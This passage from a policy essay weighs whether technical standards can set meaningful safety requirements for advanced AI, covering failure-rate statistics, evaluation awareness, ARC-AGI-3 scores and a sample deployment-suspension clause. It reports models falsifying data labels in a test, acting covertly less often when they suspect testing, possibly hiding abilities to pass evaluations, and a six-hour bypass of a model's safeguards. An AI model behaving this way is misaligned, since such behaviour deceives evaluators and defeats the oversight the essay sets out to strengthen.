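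A substitute for a formal standard has advantages while the subject changes this fast, because frequent revision would be much harder if every change needed an enquiry and a vote. A standard based on Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 would have been out of date within 16 months, when the company added the risk of models resisting shutdown. Within two years, TC260 went from warning about future AI to describing reported incidents.

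The drawback is that results remain hard to compare. One signatory of the Code could stop at a 20% success rate in tests of self-copying, while another could use easier tasks and stop at 40%. The AI Office might see both reports, but a customer or a foreign regulator would see only summaries. California's auditors would face the same difficulty if the state copied the Illinois law, because each company would have its own criteria.

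Incident reporting is the best candidate for an early standard. The Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all require reports, and SC 42, the international AI committee, is already working on common data for these reports. Qiao and colleagues examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A common format would give the other countries a starting point.

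## Whether a standard can set a meaningful requirement for advanced AI

A common format for incident reports would help regulators learn from failures after a model's release. It is harder to write a standard that keeps a developer from releasing a dangerous model in the first place, and sceptics doubt that a committee can do it. Their argument has four premises:

1. A requirement needs a repeatable measurement.
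2. Measurements of dangerous capabilities, and of human control over AI, are immature.
3. AI capabilities change faster than committees work.
4. Consensus removes whatever major members oppose.

If all four are true, a committee can write either a precise requirement that is out of date by the time it is published or a vague one that any developer can meet. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, similarly argues that committees must either revise specific requirements as fast as the technology changes or fall back on phrases such as "best practices", which give auditors little guidance.

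### Requirements that need no safety score

A standard can set a meaningful numerical limit only if the results can be measured reliably. "No more than one unauthorised payment in 10,000 tasks" means little until two laboratories can run the tasks and get similar results. But some requirements don't depend on measuring safety. ISO and IEC ask only that an outsider be able to verify a requirement, and an outsider who doesn't know how safe a model is can still verify that its developer kept a log or gave a laboratory access to the model.

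EU law already contains a requirement of this kind. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts during use in ways its provider cannot trace. This requirement doesn't need an agreed limit on drift, because a provider fails if it cannot show what changed.

A committee can also set numerical requirements for the safeguards instead of the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that standards for monitoring specify how quickly a monitor detects a problem and how often it raises a false alarm. A laboratory could plant 200 unauthorised payments in an agent's records and count how many the monitor reports within a minute. Two laboratories running this test should get similar results, but they would be less likely to agree on whether the agent would ever make such a payment itself.

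### How many trials a rare failure takes

Suppose testers run an agent *n* times under the same conditions, with each run independent, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For small rates, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

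| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million payments |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials if none fails, and about 4.7 million if one does. A computer can simulate that many payments. But if a biologist has to spend an hour judging each answer about a pathogen, three million answers would take one person about 1,700 working years.

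The bound also holds only for the conditions of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, gave the model a simulated research task where it could falsify data labels. In 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, the model falsified nothing, which gives an upper bound of 0.015%. Without that explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, more than ten times the bound. A developer could therefore report the first result accurately without disclosing that the model falsified labels under a different prompt.

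Dangerous capabilities are easier to test for than rare failures. A model that can help make a weapon in one attempt out of five is dangerous, and testers don't need millions of trials to notice, since 14 independent attempts have a better than 95% chance of producing at least one success. The number of trials needed is therefore a strong objection to a clause that certifies an agent as almost never misbehaving, but a weak one to a clause that stops a model after it has shown a dangerous ability.

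### Models that recognise tests

The formula assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in real use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes it harder to test them reliably before release.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by showing 12 models a mixture of records from tests and from real use and asking which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors. The experiment measured only whether models can spot a test when asked, not whether they act on that knowledge.

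There is also evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo in which researchers changed how much a model reasoned about its situation. The model behaved covertly more often when it did less of this reasoning, and less often when the researchers introduced thoughts about being tested.

Suppose an agent misbehaves only when it thinks its actions are real, and it recognises 90% of tests. Of 20,000 clean runs, only 2,000 then count as evidence about real use, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 0.015% to 0.15%. If it recognises every test, no number of clean runs gives a bound. Testers don't know what share of tests an agent recognises. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how long it could reason, but it may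 have noticed in others without mentioning it. Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

A model that suspects a situation is simulated can also seem less safe than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects during simulated security exercises, but could not yet tell how much of this was because the model believed the targets were fake.

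Volkswagen's diesel cars had the same problem with much simpler technology. Their software detected when they were in a laboratory emissions test and cleaned the exhaust more thoroughly than on the road. Since 2017 the EU has also tested new car models in real traffic. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to replay real tasks. When OpenAI did this with about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them. That rate is much lower than in Apollo's tests, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

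If a model knows it is being tested, that casts more doubt on a good result than on a bad one. A model can pass a capability test by hiding its knowledge of pathogens, but it cannot fail by pretending to have knowledge it lacks. A standard can therefore rely on a failed capability test even if the model knew it was being tested.

### From naming a risk to testing for it

Testing lags behind the lists of risks. For example, the Chinese institute CAICT names frontier risks such as deception and loss of control in its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, but it scheduled only part of the benchmark for the first half of 2026. AI Safety in China found it unclear when the rest would follow.

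Companies could register for assessments in June and July, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The newsletter highlighted tests of coding models, development platforms, smartphones, automated security work by agents, and autonomy in coding. These are useful subjects, but a developer could do well on all five without anyone checking whether its model deceives people.

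The schedule shows that a well-funded institute with a mandate, a laboratory and willing companies can announce a category long before it has a routine test. A committee that copied the benchmark's headings into a standard would also have categories without routine tests, and fewer people to develop the tests. The schedule doesn't prove that deception is untestable, because CAICT may have started with the products that its companies sell.

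Test results also depend on choices that a standard would have to specify. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of general ability that uses puzzle games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning between steps, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If a standard prescribed the simpler set-up, results would be easy to compare but would badly underestimate what a customer with better software could do. For dangerous capabilities, a standard should require the strongest set-up available to the developer, even though results from different companies would then be less comparable.

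Outsiders often can't see these choices. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a developer that says outside testers found its model gave no significant help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. To check that claim, a reader needs the test protocol and the reason for the threshold used to define "significant", and developers almost never publish either. A standard could already require developers to publish both, because this doesn't depend on better measurement methods.

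### Eight months of scores and twelve weeks of comments

The sceptics are largely right about speed. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the games on 27 March and reported that people could solve all of them. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at the time. ARC Prize's *Results* gives the later scores.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
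| 27 March | Best available at launch | Below 1% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

A European enquiry lasts 12 weeks. If one had opened on 9 July, its draft could have given the best published score as about 8%. The enquiry would have closed on 1 October, four weeks after a model reached 99.95%. The whole rise from March to November took 34 weeks, less than the 36 weeks that three consecutive enquiries would take, and the enquiry is only one part of the procedure.

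The comparison is limited because the games don't measure danger and the two highest scores come from the more generous set-up. Even so, Astra scored 62.7% on the simpler set-up, far above anything available in March. If a committee had used the games to decide which agents need stricter safeguards, it would have had to rewrite its threshold before receiving the first comments.

Some requirements in a standard last longer. "The developer shall test the model before release" was as sensible in November as in March. The tasks and limits go out of date, so a committee could put the lasting duties in the standard and the tests in a separate list that a smaller body updates every few months. ISO and IEC already allow this, because an undated reference to another document points to its latest edition.

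The drawback is that whoever controls the list can change the requirement without a vote by any national body. A test that a company passed in June might be much harder by September. In Europe the arrangement might also fail legally, because a clause that merely refers to another standard doesn't count as covering a legal requirement. The standard itself would have to state the whole duty, leaving only the details of the tests to the list.

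### What consensus removes

The last premise is strongest for ISO and IEC. Nobody commissions an ISO/IEC standard, so a large group of companies or countries can insist on "should" instead of "shall" without anyone rejecting the result. In Europe the Commission can refuse to cite a weak text, and in China a regulator can propose a mandatory one. Major members still have influence in both places, but softening a text may not get them what they want.

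European members can also reject a draft. The enquiry on EN 18286, the quality management standard, failed in January 2026 because too few countries voted in favour and they represented too small a share of the population. ETUC reports that the draft drew 1,288 comments, which the experts were to settle at a five-day meeting in London. CEN and CENELEC still adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Opposition delayed the standard but did not prevent its adoption. A country can also vote against a draft because it is too weak.

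Competing companies and countries agree on more than the premise suggests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) brought together more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and CAICT. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including auditability and the ability to interrupt an agent. The contributors spoke for themselves, and it is easier to agree on a principle than on a clause that could block a product. But the report also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

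### What a committee could require now

Where nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards require staged release with safeguards and monitoring for early signs of harm. They also call for detailed logs, incident response, tests by people independent of the development team, and an assurance case (a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence). The clauses below are invented, but a developer could fail to meet any of them today.

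| Practice | What a clause could require | How a developer would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Limit the first month to 1,000 users, and review all incidents before adding more | It opens the model to everyone on the first day |
| Logging | Record every use of a tool with its inputs, result and model version | A payment has no matching record |
| Incident response | Name someone who can suspend the model at any hour, and rehearse it twice a year | The model is still running after the rehearsal |
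| Independent testing | Give an outside laboratory two weeks with the version that will go on sale | The laboratory saw only an earlier version |
| Safety argument | Support every safety claim with evidence, and update it when the model changes | The evidence concerns last year's model |

The row on independent testing addresses a weakness in current practice. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way around the model's safeguards that worked on every request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported. Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. A minimum testing period would be easy to write into a standard and to check.

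Staged release also makes rare failures easier to detect. If 1,000 users each make ten payments in the first month, an agent that makes one unauthorised payment in 1,000 will probably make about ten, enough for the developer to notice before a million people have the agent. These are real payments, so it matters less whether the agent can recognise a test. But the method only suits harm that people can notice and repair. One successful biological weapon would be too many, and an agent hiding its aims could wait for the wider release.

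Older industries also required good practice before they could measure the safety they wanted. Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Testing that directly would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. DO-178, the industry's standard for flight software since the early 1980s, prescribes plans, reviews and tests instead of a failure rate, and requires more of them where a failure would be worse. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 likewise prescribes development methods for software, although it uses calculated failure rates for hardware.

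*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, cites the car industry, which has its own functional safety standard, and offshore energy. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring operators to submit a safety case for each offshore installation. The paper describes the lack of comparable standards for the most capable AI models as a gap for future research.

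Safety cases can fail too. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long record was safe. An AI developer with a popular model could easily make the same assumption. The best protection is independent testers with the right to challenge the safety case's argument.

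The comparison with aviation is weaker in two other ways. Aircraft designers improved their standards by studying crashes, but a catastrophe caused by AI might leave no chance to try again. An aircraft type also stays in service for decades, while a leading AI model may have a successor within months. The history of aviation supports requiring good practice early, but it doesn't show that good practice will be enough.

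### One clause in three systems

The practices above still let a developer release a model that has failed a test. The following clause would not:

> The developer shall run every test in Annex A before it deploys a model. If the model reaches the stop level in any test, the developer shall suspend any existing deployment within 24 hours and shall not begin or resume deployment until an independent laboratory has repeated the test on the version for release, with its safeguards in place, and recorded a result below the stop level. Deployment includes use by the developer's own staff.

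Annex A would describe each test. In one test, the model might be given a payment card and 100 attempts to rent a server and start a working copy of itself there. The stop level might be five successes. The committee would have to justify that figure, but it could choose a cautious one and revise it.

The sentence about staff matters because a model that evades control could do so before any customer sees it. It is also realistic, since OpenAI now has alignment evaluations that can block a model from internal use. The weakest part of the clause is the second test, because a model that has learned to hide an ability may pass it. The laboratory should therefore also try to get around the new safeguards and look for signs that the model recognised the test.

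ISO and IEC would probably weaken the stop level first. SC 42, their AI committee, normally leaves others to set limits, so the easiest compromise would be to let each developer choose its own level and turn Annex A into examples. If large members still objected, "shall not deploy" could become "should not deploy", and a developer could release the model and still claim conformity. The duty to run the tests and record the results is more likely to survive, because it is easy to verify and SC 42 already has a project on testing methods. On a 36-month track, a project that began in January 2027 would end in January 2030. Even if the clause survived unchanged, it would bind nobody until a law or contract referred to it.

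The European process would first delay the clause, because JTC 21 still has no order to write a standard for general-purpose models. If the committee later followed the precedent of CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management, it would also weaken the clause by removing the number and letting the developer set the stop level.

The ban on release after a failed test would be more likely to survive in Europe than at ISO. Signatories of the Code of Practice have already promised something similar, so developers would find it hard to call the ban unworkable. The Commission could also refuse to cite a version of the standard without it. Once the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal, a developer that ignored a failed test would lose its presumption of conformity, though it could still try to prove that it complied with the law in another way.

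**The Chinese process** could keep the ban and enforce it fastest, if the internet regulator, the CAC, wanted it. The CAC can already stop a chatbot from launching, and companies would find it harder to block a text the authorities had proposed. The ban would be weakened mainly in Annex A. WG9, the AI safety group, would be tempted to fill the annex with tests that laboratories can already run, such as those for leaks and forbidden content, and to leave out self-copying until a routine test existed. It could also move the stop levels to an appendix marked "for reference", as happened to four of the six pass marks for generative AI.

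Two other parts of the clause would be hard to keep in China. The existing launch controls apply to services for the public, so they might not cover a model used only by its developer's staff. Several Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, the files needed to run a copy. Once the weights are public, nobody can suspend the model within 24 hours, so the clause works only if the test comes before publication. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether it did because, as ChinAI notes, CAICT has kept most of its reported results anonymous. If Chinese regulators did the same with stop levels, a foreign buyer could not tell whether a model had passed, failed or received an exception.
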